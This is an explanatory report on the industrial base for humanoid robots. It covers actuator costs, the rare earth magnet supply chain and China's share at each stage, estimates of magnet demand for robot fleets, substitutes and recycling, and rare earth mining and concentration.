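# The industrial base for AI-driven robots: minerals, refining, magnets, components and the time needed to rebuild them

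## What a robot is made of and where its parts come from

A robot is a machine that moves in two or more axes under the control of a program and does its task with some autonomy. Robot arms have welded and painted cars for decades. A humanoid robot has a torso, arms, hands and usually legs, so that it can work in buildings and with tools made for people. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have improved the software that controls robots. This software costs almost nothing to copy, but each robot's body has to be manufactured. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts a robot's hardware into five systems: structure, actuation, power, computing and sensors. All five depend on mines, chemical plants and precision workshops, many of them in China.

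The humanoid industry is still small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, compared with some 570,000 robot arms. Other counts range from roughly 13,000 to more than 20,000. The lower figure, from the research firm Omdia, is for robots shipped and is reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). The higher figure, from the market researcher Interact Analysis, is for robots produced and is reported in *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026). The difference between shipments and production may explain some of the gap. Wang reports that only about a tenth of the 2025 robots went into real-world applications and that most of the others were used for research, data collection and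 entertainment.

### What the parts cost

McKinsey's April 2026 article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* breaks down a humanoid's bill of materials, the cost of all the parts in one unit. The table lists McKinsey's ranges alongside typical contents from VerWey's parts list.

| Subsystem | Share of parts cost | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | 20 to 30 or more electric motors, with gearboxes and joint mechanisms |
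| Sensors | 10–20% | Depth cameras, force and torque sensors, balance sensors, touch sensors in the hands |
| Computer and control | 10–15% | Onboard computer with an AI chip, microcontrollers for the joints |
| Structure | 5–10% | Frame of aluminium alloy and carbon fibre |
| Battery | 5–10% | Pack of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours |

Cooling, wiring and other items account for the rest. An actuator is the complete drive unit of a joint, made up of a motor, gears or a screw, bearings, sensors and electronics. A robot's parts cost about $30,000 to $150,000 in total, so its actuators cost between $12,000 and $90,000. The industry's usual long-term target is a total below $20,000. The actuators alone cost $12,000 to $18,000 in today's cheapest robots, so the target is out of reach unless actuators become much cheaper.

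The number of actuators in a robot explains much of their cost. An industrial arm has six or seven motors and a wheeled warehouse robot has two to four, by VerWey's count. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. Actuators are also expensive because no industry already makes them in volume, whereas batteries and computers for robots draw on industries that supply electric cars and consumer electronics. Motors are plentiful, but nobody sells a standard humanoid actuator, and each leading robot company designs its own.

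But manufacturers can depend heavily on a material that accounts for little of their costs. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* that rare earths, the group of metals that gives the strongest magnets their force, make up around 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car. Tripling their price would add 0.1% to the price of the car. Yet some carmakers stopped production lines in 2025 when Chinese export controls delayed their magnets. Robot production has the same weakness. McKinsey notes that Elon Musk has said magnet supply affected the production of Optimus.

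### How a permanent-magnet motor works

A magnetic field pushes sideways on a wire that carries current. If the wire is at right angles to the field, the force is the product of field strength, current and wire length (F = BIL). In the usual robot motor, the wire is wound into coils on a fixed ring, the stator, and the magnets sit on a rotor that turns inside or around it. The coils cannot move, so the equal and opposite force pushes the magnets round. That force times the radius is the torque, the twisting effort that moves a joint. A sensor reads the rotor's angle many times a second, and drive electronics shift the current from coil to coil to keep the coils' field about a quarter-turn (in magnetic terms) ahead of the magnets, where it produces the most torque. Torque is then proportional to current (T = kI), and the constant k grows with the strength of the magnets, the number of turns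 of wire and the size of the motor.

Strong magnets reduce the heat a motor produces. A coil's heat rises with the square of the current, so if the magnets provide twice the field, the motor needs half the current for the same torque and produces a quarter of the heat. Designers can build rotors without permanent magnets, but the motors then tend to be larger or hotter, which makes them harder to use in a joint such as an elbow. The IEA's *Rare earth elements* (April 2026) puts the energy saving of rare earth motors at about 20 to 40% compared with ordinary ones.

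The strongest magnets on the market are made of neodymium, iron and boron (NdFeB). Neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths usually sold as a mixture (NdPr), give the magnets their strength. NdFeB magnets lose their magnetism more easily when hot, especially in the opposing field that a motor's coils can produce, so magnet makers add small amounts of two heavy rare earths, dysprosium (Dy) and terbium (Tb). The best grades withstand temperatures of up to 230°C.

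A small motor spins fast and produces little torque, but a robot's shoulder needs to turn slowly with high torque. Most joints therefore contain a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. Ignoring friction, a motor that delivers 1 newton-metre at 3,000 revolutions per minute would, with a 100 to 1 reducer, turn the joint at 30 revolutions per minute with 100 newton-metres. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a humanoid and expect them to limit production before any other component does.

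### From ore to joint

A magnet in a robot's shoulder is mostly iron. Rare earths make up a little under a third of its weight, judging by IEA figures of 18,000 tonnes of rare earths in 57,000 tonnes of magnets. The seventeen rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but rich deposits are uncommon, and the metals occur together and are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate.

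The magnet's NdPr most likely came from bastnaesite or monazite in hard rock, at a mine such as Bayan Obo in China, Mountain Pass in California or Mount Weld in Australia. The mine crushes and grinds the ore, then uses gravity, froth flotation and magnets to remove most of the waste rock, leaving a concentrate. The dysprosium and terbium probably came from clays in southern China or Myanmar. These metals are loosely attached to the surface of the clay, so miners can wash them out with a leaching solution without grinding any rock.

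A chemical plant then dissolves the concentrate, removes impurities, including radioactive thorium, and precipitates a powder of mixed rare earths. Clay deposits yield a similar powder. The next step, separation, is the technical core of the chain. The plant passes the dissolved mixture through a long series of tanks, where an acidic solution meets an organic solvent. Each tank slightly shifts the proportions of the metals, and after many repetitions the plant can produce individual oxides or combined NdPr oxide.

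The next step is to turn the oxide into metal, because the oxide itself can't be used in a magnet. For light rare earths, a plant passes current through molten salt containing the oxide, and metal collects in the cell. For heavy ones, it usually heats the material with a reducing agent such as calcium. An alloy maker then melts the metal with iron and boron and casts the melt into thin flakes. A magnet factory grinds the flakes to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heats it until the grains fuse, a process called sintering. It then cuts the block to shape, coats the pieces and magnetises them. Bonded magnets, a cheaper type, consist of powder held together with plastic and are used mainly in appliances and small devices.

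The motor maker fixes the magnets to a rotor and winds the coils. The actuator maker adds a reducer, bearings, angle sensors and electronics, and the robot maker installs the finished unit in the shoulder. Materials trade more or less as commodities up to the metal stage, but a magnet factory makes each magnet to one customer's shape and magnetic specification, and the customer tests it before buying in volume. A new factory therefore has to learn to make the magnets and also get customers to approve them, a step called qualification.

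### China's share at each stage

Published figures for China's part in this chain cover different years and count different things, and some stages have no good figure. The IEA study is the fullest source for materials and magnets, and the agency's later *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) updates its number for refining. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives a count of producers at the metal-making stage. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* covers several actuator parts, the trade publisher Humanoid.guide (2026) covers gears and actuator assembly, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* covers finished machines.

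| Stage | China's share | Year | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine and concentrate | 60% | 2024 | Mined output of Nd, Pr, Dy and Tb | IEA |
| Separation and refining | 85% | 2025 | Refined rare earth output | IEA |
| Metal and alloy | No comparable figure | 2026 | One metal producer outside Asia | Sanderson |
| Magnet | 94% | 2024 | Output of sintered magnets | IEA |
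| Motor | No figure for whole motors | 2026* | 90% of capacity for the magnets inside them | McKinsey |
| Actuator: bearings | 40% | 2026* | Capacity, precision bearings | McKinsey |
| Actuator: angle sensors | 40% | 2026* | Capacity, encoders and position sensors | McKinsey |
| Actuator: drive electronics | 30% | 2026* | Capacity, driver boards and power electronics | McKinsey |
| Actuator: reducers | 42% | 2026* | Harmonic drives, a compact type | Humanoid.guide |
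| Actuator: assembly | 55% | 2026* | Assembly of complete modules | Humanoid.guide |
| Robot | Over 80% | 2025 | Humanoids installed, by location | Counterpoint Research |

*Year of publication.

The mining figure covers only the four metals used in NdFeB magnets. For rare earth mining as a whole, McKinsey puts China's share at about 69%. The IEA estimates that Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, both heavy rare earths, in 2024. Myanmar has sent its raw material to China for processing for decades, and Sanderson considers China's reliance on this supply a strategic weakness.

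Refining is the only early stage where China's share is falling. It dropped from 91% in 2024 to 85% a year later, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, and the IEA expects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. China's share of magnet production has risen. In 2005 China made about half the world's sintered magnets and Japan made nearly all the rest, but Japan now makes around 5%. The single metal producer in Sanderson's count is Less Common Metals in Ellesmere Port, England. That count may be slightly too strict, because the IEA also lists an American metal-making firm, Phoenix Tailings, among existing sites with plans to expand. On either count, there are very few metal producers outside Asia.

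Further down the table, the Chinese share falls to well under half and then climbs again. An American or German robot maker can buy bearings from Germany, encoders from Japan and harmonic drives from Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that Humanoid.guide credits with half of that market, but it has very few sources of magnets outside China. The actuator figures are uncertain. Humanoid.guide values the humanoid actuator market at only $150 million in 2024, so a few contracts can change the shares substantially. The robot figure records where humanoids were deployed, which is only indirect evidence of where they were made. Omdia's data do support the general picture, with Chinese companies shipping most of the 2025 total. AgiBot of Shanghai alone shipped 5,168 units, or about 40% of that total.

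### Three degrees of self-sufficiency

"Making robots at home" can mean at least three things, and estimates of how long it would take differ partly because they are based on different meanings.

The first degree is domestic assembly from imported parts. A country at this level has its own final factory and workers but imports its actuators, or at least the magnets and gears for them. This level is the quickest to reach, but it isn't cheap. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Domestic assembly also gives little protection, because if imports stop, the assembly line soon has to stop too.

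At the second degree, a country and its allies control the whole chain from the mine up. Parts of such a chain exist. The Australian company Lynas mines at Mount Weld and refines in Malaysia, with Japanese state-backed finance that secures material for manufacturers in Japan. But the volumes are far too small. The IEA estimates that the countries other than China and Myanmar have enough capacity to cover 45% of their own demand for mined magnet rare earths, 20% for refined material and 14% for magnets. Including allies in the definition matters, because even China depends on Myanmar and lacks a purely domestic chain for heavy rare earths.

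At the third degree, an industry also makes the machine tools, furnaces and chemicals it needs to renew itself. An industry at the second degree can keep its existing plants running for a while, but it must buy new presses and electrolysis cells abroad when the old ones wear out or when it wants to build another plant. Outside China, equipment for metal, alloy and magnet production can cost 5 to 12 times as much, according to the IEA, and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. The few Western and Japanese firms that could supply it mostly build machines for other uses and have to adapt them. The scarcest machine may be the one that diffuses heavy rare earths into the surface of a finished magnet, which has only one supplier outside China and costs about 12 times as much there as in China. Chemicals are easier to find, since many countries have a chemical industry, but they also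 tend to cost more outside China, and the IEA names sulphuric acid as a recent bottleneck. Some of the shortage is of skills that workers learn mostly by practice, such as running a sintering furnace so that every batch meets the specification.

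## How much magnet material a robot fleet would need

The size of the magnet industry a country would have to build depends on how many robots it wants each year and how much magnet material each one contains. Robot makers do not disclose the grades of magnet in their joints, so analysts must infer them. Emerson Alden (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a step-by-step calculation and concluded that a humanoid contains about 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium.

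### The calculation for one robot

Alden starts from published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kg of NdFeB magnets per humanoid. In *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readies, Germany's NEURA raises $1.4B*, Adamas Intelligence, a consultancy specialising in rare earths and battery metals, assumes 30 to 40 independent joint movements per robot and calculates that 10,000 robots consume over 30 tonnes, or a little more than 3 kg each. Argus Media's *US' Tesla to advance humanoid robot production* (2026) cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg. A typical robot may therefore need slightly more than 3.25 kg, the midpoint of Alden's range.

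The second step is to estimate the magnets' heat grade. Magnet makers grade NdFeB by the temperature it withstands, from N (standard) through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH. Higher grades normally contain more dysprosium or terbium. Alden assumes that robots use equal amounts of H grade, which withstands 120°C, and SH grade, which withstands 150°C. The evidence for this is indirect. The manufacturer Kollmorgen sells robot-joint motors whose copper coils can reach 155°C, and the magnets in a motor stay cooler than the coils.

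Alden takes the composition of each grade from a table the US Department of Energy published in 2022. A kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 g of dysprosium and 272 g of NdPr, and a kilogram of SH grade contains 42 g and 258 g. Both add up to 300 g, so each extra gram of dysprosium replaces a gram of NdPr. Manufacturers can often cut the dysprosium by half or more through grain-boundary diffusion, which concentrates it at the edges of the magnet's grains. Alden therefore halves the dysprosium and increases the NdPr by the same amount.

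| | Dysprosium | NdPr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of H-grade magnet, dysprosium halved | 14 g | 286 g |
| 1 kg of SH-grade magnet, dysprosium halved | 21 g | 279 g |
| 1 kg of an equal mix | 17.5 g | 282.5 g |
| Robot with 2 kg of magnets | 35 g | 0.57 kg |
| Robot with 4.5 kg of magnets | 79 g | 1.3 kg |

### One million and ten million robots a year

The next table shows how much magnet material robot fleets would need at 3.25 kg of magnets per robot, and compares the totals with electric cars and world supply. Terbium gives the same heat resistance as dysprosium with less material, so Alden counts each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium. The world figure for magnets is an upper limit because it assumes that all the magnet rare earths sold in 2024 went into magnets, at 300 g per kilogram of magnet.

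| | 1 million robots | 10 million robots | Electric cars sold in 2025 | World supply, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 3,250 t | 32,500 t | 30,100 t | Up to 300,000 t |
| NdPr | 920 t | 9,200 t | About 7,600 t | 87,000 t |
| Heavy rare earths, as dysprosium | 57 t | 570 t | 1,470 t | 4,700 t |

Building a million robots a year would take about 1% each of the world supply of NdPr and heavy rare earths. Ten million a year would take about 11% of the NdPr and 12% of the heavy rare earths, and other industries already use all of that supply. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths to grow by a third, or some 30,000 tonnes, between 2024 and 2030. Ten million robots would need an amount equal to about a third of that increase.

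An electric car uses less magnet material than a humanoid but needs higher grades. Alden puts the average at 1.4 kg per car, including cars whose motors have no magnets. Drive motors run hot, so carmakers typically choose EH or AH grades, in which heavy rare earths make up 4.25 to 5.5% of the weight even after diffusion. In the magnets of Alden's robot, they make up 1.75%. The average electric car therefore needs as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots, and the electric cars sold in 2025 needed the same amount as 26 million robots would.

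But ten million robots would need more NdPr than all those cars. Growth in robot production would therefore shift demand towards the light rare earths, which are easier to find outside China. Even so, refineries outside China produce only about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year by Alden's count, less than ten million robots would need.

The car figures are uncertain. The IEA gives 2 to 4 kg of magnets per drive motor, whereas Alden's average is 1.56 kg. But the IEA also attributes 9% of magnet rare earth demand to electric cars, which is roughly 1.6 kg for each of the 17 million sold in 2024, close to Alden's figure. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* forecasts more than 60,000 tonnes for the electric and hybrid car industry in 2025, twice Alden's total. That figure may include the many small motors elsewhere in a car. If Argus's figure is right and the magnet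 grades are the same, a year's car production needs as much heavy rare earth as about 50 million robots.

### If the assumed heat grade is wrong

Alden estimates that raising or lowering the average grade by one step would change the dysprosium needed by up to 50%. The grade could well be higher than assumed, because designers may want a safety margin. A motor that holds a heavy load without turning produces heat continuously, and short bursts of high torque expose the magnets to a strong opposing field. The table applies several assumptions to a robot with 3.25 kg of magnets.

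| Assumption | Dysprosium per robot | Share of world heavy rare earth supply for 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| One grade lower | 28 g | 6% |
| Alden's estimate | 57 g | 12% |
| One grade higher | 85 g | 18% |
| Alden's grades without diffusion | 114 g | 24% |
| Same magnets as an electric car | 158 g | 34% |

The NdPr requirement hardly changes with magnet grade. Moving up one grade adds about 9 g of dysprosium per kilogram of magnet and removes about 9 g of NdPr, or 3% of the NdPr. An error in the assumed grade therefore mainly affects the estimate for heavy rare earths, where supply is most concentrated.

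Future robots may also need less dysprosium than any row in the table shows. The IEA places NdFeB magnets with little or no heavy rare earth content between pilot and commercial scale, and lists robotics among their uses. Since China introduced export controls in April 2025, some magnet makers have also replaced dysprosium and terbium with gadolinium or holmium, two other rare earths.

### How many robots companies may build

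The number of robots is far more uncertain than the contents of each one. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) forecast shipments of 1.4 million in 2035. The bank had just raised its estimate fourfold because AI had improved and component costs had fallen faster than it expected. It appears to have kept to that forecast since. In *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026), it expects Korean companies to build or supply parts for 412,000 humanoids in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a total just under 1.4 million.

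The Bank of America Institute reports a forecast about seven times as high as Goldman's for the same year. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) forecasts half of Goldman's number. Adamas Intelligence expects robotics to become the largest use of NdFeB magnets by 2040, and thinks yearly robot sales could reach tens of millions or more. Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040, which Alden calculates would mean building nearly a billion a year throughout the 2030s.

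| Forecast | Robots per year | Year | Magnets, at 3.25 kg per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | Over 700,000 | 2035 | 2,300 t |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.4 million | 2035 | 4,600 t |
| Bank of America Institute | 10 million | 2035 | 32,500 t |
| Adamas Intelligence, possible sales | Tens of millions or more | 2040 | 65,000 t for 20 million |
| Musk, as converted by Alden | Nearly 1 billion | Average for the 2030s | About 3 million t |

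Expected shipments in 2026 give some indication of which forecasts for 2035 are plausible. Bank of America expects 90,000 robots to ship in 2026, up from 20,000 in 2025. Shipments would then have to grow by about 26% a year to reach Interact Analysis's figure for 2035, 36% to reach Goldman's and 69% to reach Bank of America's own. All three rates are much lower than the 350% growth expected for 2026.

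Actual production supports the view that 2026 is a year of rapid growth. AgiBot shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, and Adamas Intelligence reports that the company built its 15,000th in June 2026. However, most of the 2025 robots went to research, data collection and entertainment, which are markets too small to absorb millions of machines. The higher forecasts depend on robots becoming useful enough for factories, warehouses and eventually households to buy them in volume.

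Humanoid robots would add to magnet demand well before 2035. Adamas thinks the production programmes already announced could require nearly 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2028, enough for about 330,000 humanoids at its figure of 3 kg per robot. Market participants cited by Argus Media expect 890,000 humanoids in 2030, requiring 3,200 tonnes of magnets.

### A fleet and a yearly output are different things

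Musk's 10 billion is the number of robots in existence at one time, whereas magnet production is an amount per year. S&P Global (2026) quotes Ryan Castilloux, the managing director of Adamas Intelligence, as saying that 10 billion robots would require more than 100 times current global production of NdFeB magnets. The arithmetic is sound, since 10 billion robots with 3.25 kg of magnets each would contain 32.5 million tonnes, and the world makes at most 300,000 tonnes a year. But this means more than a hundred years of output at today's rate, not that magnet factories would have to become a hundred times larger.

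How much magnet output would have to grow depends on how quickly manufacturers build the robots. If they built a billion a year for ten years, they would need 3.25 million tonnes of magnets a year, about 11 times current output. If production instead started at 20,000 robots in 2025, it would have to multiply by about 2.3 each year to reach the same total of ten billion by 2040. Manufacturers would then build nearly 6 billion robots in 2040 alone, which would require more than 60 times today's magnet output.

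Yearly robot production needs to cover both growth of the fleet and replacement of worn-out robots. The number replaced each year is roughly the size of the fleet divided by a robot's working life. S&P Global reports that Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids by mid-century. If a robot lasts ten years, an assumption made here for illustration, maintaining a fleet of a billion would require 100 million new robots a year. Those would contain 325,000 tonnes of magnets, slightly more than the world now makes in a year.

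Musk's predictions also vary. Adamas Intelligence's *Robotics are the new frontier of rare earths demand* attributes to him a prediction of 1 billion humanoids in operation by the 2040s, compared with the 10 billion that Castilloux discusses.

Copper is much less of a constraint. Castilloux says that 10 billion humanoids could consume four times the world's current yearly copper production. At the same rate, ten million robots would need 0.4% of a year's production. S&P Global also cites one of its own studies, in which 10 billion robots in operation by 2040 require another 16.5 million tonnes of copper. It is unclear from the article whether this is a one-off total, which would be 1.65 kg per robot, or a yearly amount, which would be 16.5 kg per robot if a billion were built each year. Castilloux's estimate implies up to about 12 kg per robot. S&P Global expects copper to be 10 million tonnes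 short by 2040 even without demand from robots, so robot makers may face high copper prices, but mainly because of demand from other industries.

### Using gears to reduce the need for magnets

Industries have cut their use of rare earths before. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese companies, with government support, redesigned motors for vehicles, industrial equipment and hard disk drives. The IEA puts Japan's rare earth demand today at nearly 30% below the 2010 level, although some of the fall may be due to magnet production moving to China.

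To use less magnet material, robot makers can start with higher gear ratios. Because a reducer multiplies torque, a motor with a 100 to 1 ratio needs only a tenth of the torque it would need with a 10 to 1 ratio, so both the motor and its magnets can be much smaller. Alden attributes much of the range from 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets per robot to this choice. Western humanoids tend to use harmonic drives, which have high ratios, and are at the lower end. Chinese humanoids tend to use quasi-direct drives, which combine a large motor with very little gearing, and are at the upper end. Making ten million robots a year would take 20,000 tonnes of magnets at the lower end and 45,000 tonnes at the upper end.

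High gear ratios have mechanical disadvantages. The motor has to spin faster for the same joint speed, and more of its energy is lost to friction in the gears. The joint also becomes harder to push from outside, because the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, rises with the square of the ratio. When a foot hits the ground, a highly geared knee or ankle yields less and the gears take more of the shock. High ratios therefore suit shoulders, elbows and waists better than legs that have to run or jump.

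They also suit companies that can buy precision gears more easily than magnets. Denain and Rivière expect reducers to be the first component to limit humanoid production, but Alden argues that reducers do not hold back Western manufacturers.

### Ferrite magnets and motors without magnets

Ferrite is a cheap ceramic magnet based on iron oxide, and manufacturers already use it in loudspeakers, appliances and small motors. Engineers compare magnets by their maximum energy product, which measures the magnetic energy a magnet can supply per unit of volume. The IEA gives 3 to 5 megagauss-oersteds for ferrite and about 30 to 45 for NdFeB magnets with little or no heavy rare earth. The energy product rises with the square of the field, so ferrite, with about a tenth of the energy product, produces about a third of the field. A ferrite motor of the same size would need about three times the current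 for the same torque and would produce roughly ten times the heat in its coils.

Designers avoid the extra heat by making the motor larger. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30% heavier than an NdFeB motor with the same torque, and thinks such motors could probably work in most joints. The IEA rates ferrite less favourably, describing it as heavy, brittle, weak at high temperatures and inefficient in compact motors.

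A motor's position also matters, because the shoulder has to lift the motor in the elbow, and the elbow has to lift the motor in the wrist. Extra weight does the least harm in the waist, hips and shoulders. Fingers have little room for larger motors, but Alden notes that hands account for only a modest share of a robot's magnets. A manufacturer could keep NdFeB in the hands and still save most of the rare earths.

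A motor can also work without permanent magnets, by using current to create the rotor's field. Some electric cars already have such motors. They are less suited to robot joints, which spend much of their time holding still. Both kinds of motor need current to hold up a load, but a magnet-free motor also needs current for the rotor's field, so it drains the battery faster and heats up more. Within a robot, magnet-free motors would work best in the wheels of a wheeled base, which mostly turn rather than hold.

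Alden sees more potential in cars, where wider use of magnet-free motors would free magnets for robots. By Alden's figures, a 10% cut in the magnets used by electric cars would free enough heavy rare earths for about 2.6 million robots a year, but enough NdPr for only about 800,000.

### Iron nitride magnets

Iron nitride contains only iron and nitrogen, both abundant, and in theory it could be nearly as strong a magnet as NdFeB. The IEA gives a theoretical energy product of about 35 to 40 megagauss-oersteds. In April 2026 the IEA still placed the technology between laboratory and pilot stage, with limited heat stability, a risk of nitrogen loss, and unproven durability.

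The American company Niron Magnetics is nonetheless planning large factories. Its first full-scale plant, in Sartell, Minnesota, is due to open in 2027 with a capacity of up to 1,500 tons a year. Newsroom America reports that the US Department of War committed $150 million to it in August 2026. In November Niron Magnetics (2026) announced a $1.8 billion plant in Alabama. This plant would make 10,000 tons a year, with construction starting in 2028 and production in 2029, according to Investing News Network's *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (2026).

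Together the two plants could make about 4% of the world's current magnet tonnage. That would be enough for more than three million robots a year if a kilogram of iron nitride could replace a kilogram of NdFeB, which is the main uncertainty. Niron says that customers already use its magnets in AI infrastructure, cars, defence, industrial equipment and consumer electronics, but these uses differ widely in how much heat and opposing magnetic field a magnet must withstand.

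To calculate how much larger or heavier a joint's motor would have to be, a designer needs the magnet's measured strength at working temperature and its resistance to demagnetisation. Production capacity in tons doesn't provide this information. Given the concerns about heat, the magnets are more likely to be used first in lightly loaded joints, such as the neck and wrists, than in hips and knees. Two Japanese companies, Proterial and Aichi Steel, are also developing magnets without rare earths, according to S&P Global.

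### Recycling

Recycling has no penalty in weight or heat, because recyclers can separate old magnets into pure oxides that factories can make into new magnets for any joint. The IEA projects that, with the right policies, recycling could reduce the need for mined magnet rare earths by 35% by 2050. Today, however, close to three-quarters of recycled supply is manufacturing scrap, most of it in China.

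Cutting and grinding magnets to shape turns much of a factory's material into scrap. USA Rare Earth, which has a magnet plant in Stillwater, Oklahoma, expects scrap to supply up to 30% of its future oxide needs, S&P Global reported in July 2026. Alden's calculation counts only the rare earths in finished magnets. A plant that threw away 30% of its rare earths as scrap would have to buy about 40% more oxide than Alden calculated.

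Old robots will supply little magnet material while production is growing quickly. If robots last eight years and output rises by 86% a year, the average rate in Bank of America's forecast from 2025 to 2035, the robots retired each year would contain less than 1% of the magnet material needed for new ones. If output rises by 28% a year, the rate at which Adamas Intelligence expects magnet demand from robotics to grow until 2040, they would contain about 14%.

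Recyclers can also use magnets from old cars, wind turbines and electronics. But the magnets in electronics are small and hard to remove, and few electric cars or wind turbines have yet reached the end of their lives. The IEA expects the supply of magnets from discarded products to grow by only 50% by 2035.

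## Mining: from deposit to concentrate

*Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, reports that the world's reserves, the known ore that companies could extract profitably today, contain more than 75 million tonnes of rare earth oxide. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes in 2025, so the reserves would last around 190 years at that rate. The number of working mines limits supply far more than the amount of ore does.

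Few deposits are worth mining, because most rock contains rare earths only as scattered atoms. *Restoring American Rare Earth Independence* (Ye and Burch, 2026) puts typical rare earth ores at 0.5 to 6% metal, compared with 25 to 65% for iron and aluminium ores. Low grade is only part of the problem, since copper mines make money from ore with less than 1% copper. A rare earth company also has to find a mineral that existing commercial processes can treat, pay to separate the elements, and sell or store the ones few customers want.

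Each deposit has its own fixed mix of rare earths, so a mine cannot dig up one without the others. The elements occur together because their ions carry the same charge and are nearly the same size, which lets them replace one another freely when a mineral crystallises. At Mountain Pass in California, the rare earths are 49.9% cerium, 32.6% lanthanum, 12.1% neodymium and 4.3% praseodymium, according to SRK Consulting's *SEC Technical Report Summary* (2026), a study for the mine's owner, MP Materials. Each extra tonne of neodymium therefore comes with about four tonnes of cerium and nearly three of lanthanum. In 2025 cerium oxide sold for $1.71 a kilogram, lanthanum oxide for $1.00 and neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide for $69, by Johnston's figures. NdPr makes up about a sixth of the ore's rare earth content by weight but, at those prices, around 90% of its value.

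### Hard rock and clay

Mountain Pass in the United States and Mount Weld in Australia are both carbonatites, unusual igneous rocks made largely of carbonate minerals. The rare earths they contain are mainly light ones. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide in 2025, nearly all of it at Mountain Pass, and Australia mined 29,000 tonnes.

Clay deposits form where a warm, wet climate slowly breaks down granite. Water carries the released rare earths downwards, and they stick to the surfaces of clay particles. Some of these clays are unusually rich in heavy rare earths. Ye and Burch trace the discovery of such clays to southern China in 1970 and estimate that clays now supply about 80% of the world's heavy rare earths. Most clay mining outside China is in Myanmar, where output fell from 27,000 tonnes in 2024 to 22,000 in 2025, judging by Chinese import records. Serra Verde,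 in the Brazilian state of Goiás, is the only mine outside Asia that produces both light and heavy rare earths.

### From rock to concentrate

At Mountain Pass, a contractor drills holes in the floor of the pit, fills them with explosives and blasts the rock in steps about 9 metres high. Loaders fill trucks that carry roughly 93 tonnes each. By the end of its planned life the pit will be about a kilometre across and 400 metres deep, and the mine will have moved 5.8 tonnes of waste rock for every tonne of ore.

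Crushers break up the ore, and a ball mill, a rotating drum partly filled with steel balls, grinds it in water until most grains consist of a single mineral. The plant then separates out the bastnaesite by froth flotation. It heats the slurry with steam and adds reagents that make the bastnaesite grains repel water. The grains stick to air bubbles rising through the tank and collect in the froth, while most of the waste minerals stay behind. Operators repeat this step to clean the froth, then thicken and filter it. Producing a purer concentrate usually means losing more bastnaesite.

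In 2024, MP Materials' plant recovered 70.1% of the rare earths in its ore. In the first nine months of 2025, it recovered 76.0% from ore of almost the same grade, which meant about 8% more product per tonne of ore. The concentrate in that period contained 62.5% rare earth oxide. SRK attributes the improvement to new reagents, better blending of ores and the steam heating.

The rest of the ore becomes a finely ground waste called tailings. MP Materials filters the water out of the tailings and stacks them dry. Tailings and waste rock can release metals and dust for decades, so the company has to provide financial guarantees, currently about $46 million, for closing the site.

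Thorium, a radioactive metal, is a harder problem because flotation does not remove it when it sits inside the rare earth mineral. It goes with the concentrate to the chemical plant, which has to remove and store it. Econofact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* lists thorium and uranium among the wastes of refining, along with strong acids, cadmium, lead and arsenic. Thorium occurs mainly in monazite, which was the main rare earth ore until the 1950s, when concern about the radioactive waste helped bastnaesite replace it.

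### Washing rare earths out of clay

Miners in southern China and Myanmar leach clay by injecting an ammonium salt solution into the ground. Ammonium ions replace the rare earth ions on the clay, and the rare earths dissolve and drain downhill to collection ponds. Workers then add a chemical that makes the rare earths settle out as a powder. The method is cheap and needs little equipment, which is one reason illegal mines spread easily.

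The main waste from in-situ leaching is the solution that escapes, which can carry ammonium and dissolved metals into groundwater and rivers. The soaked hillsides can also slide. Econofact cites a 2019 Chinese government estimate of $5.5 billion to clean up illegal rare earth mining sites.

Serra Verde digs up its clay and treats it in a plant on site. The ore is shallow and soft enough to mine without blasting or crushing, according to Mugglehead's *USA Rare Earth to takeover major Brazilian mine site in US$2.8B deal*. USA Rare Earth has since completed its purchase of Serra Verde, Krishnan reports.

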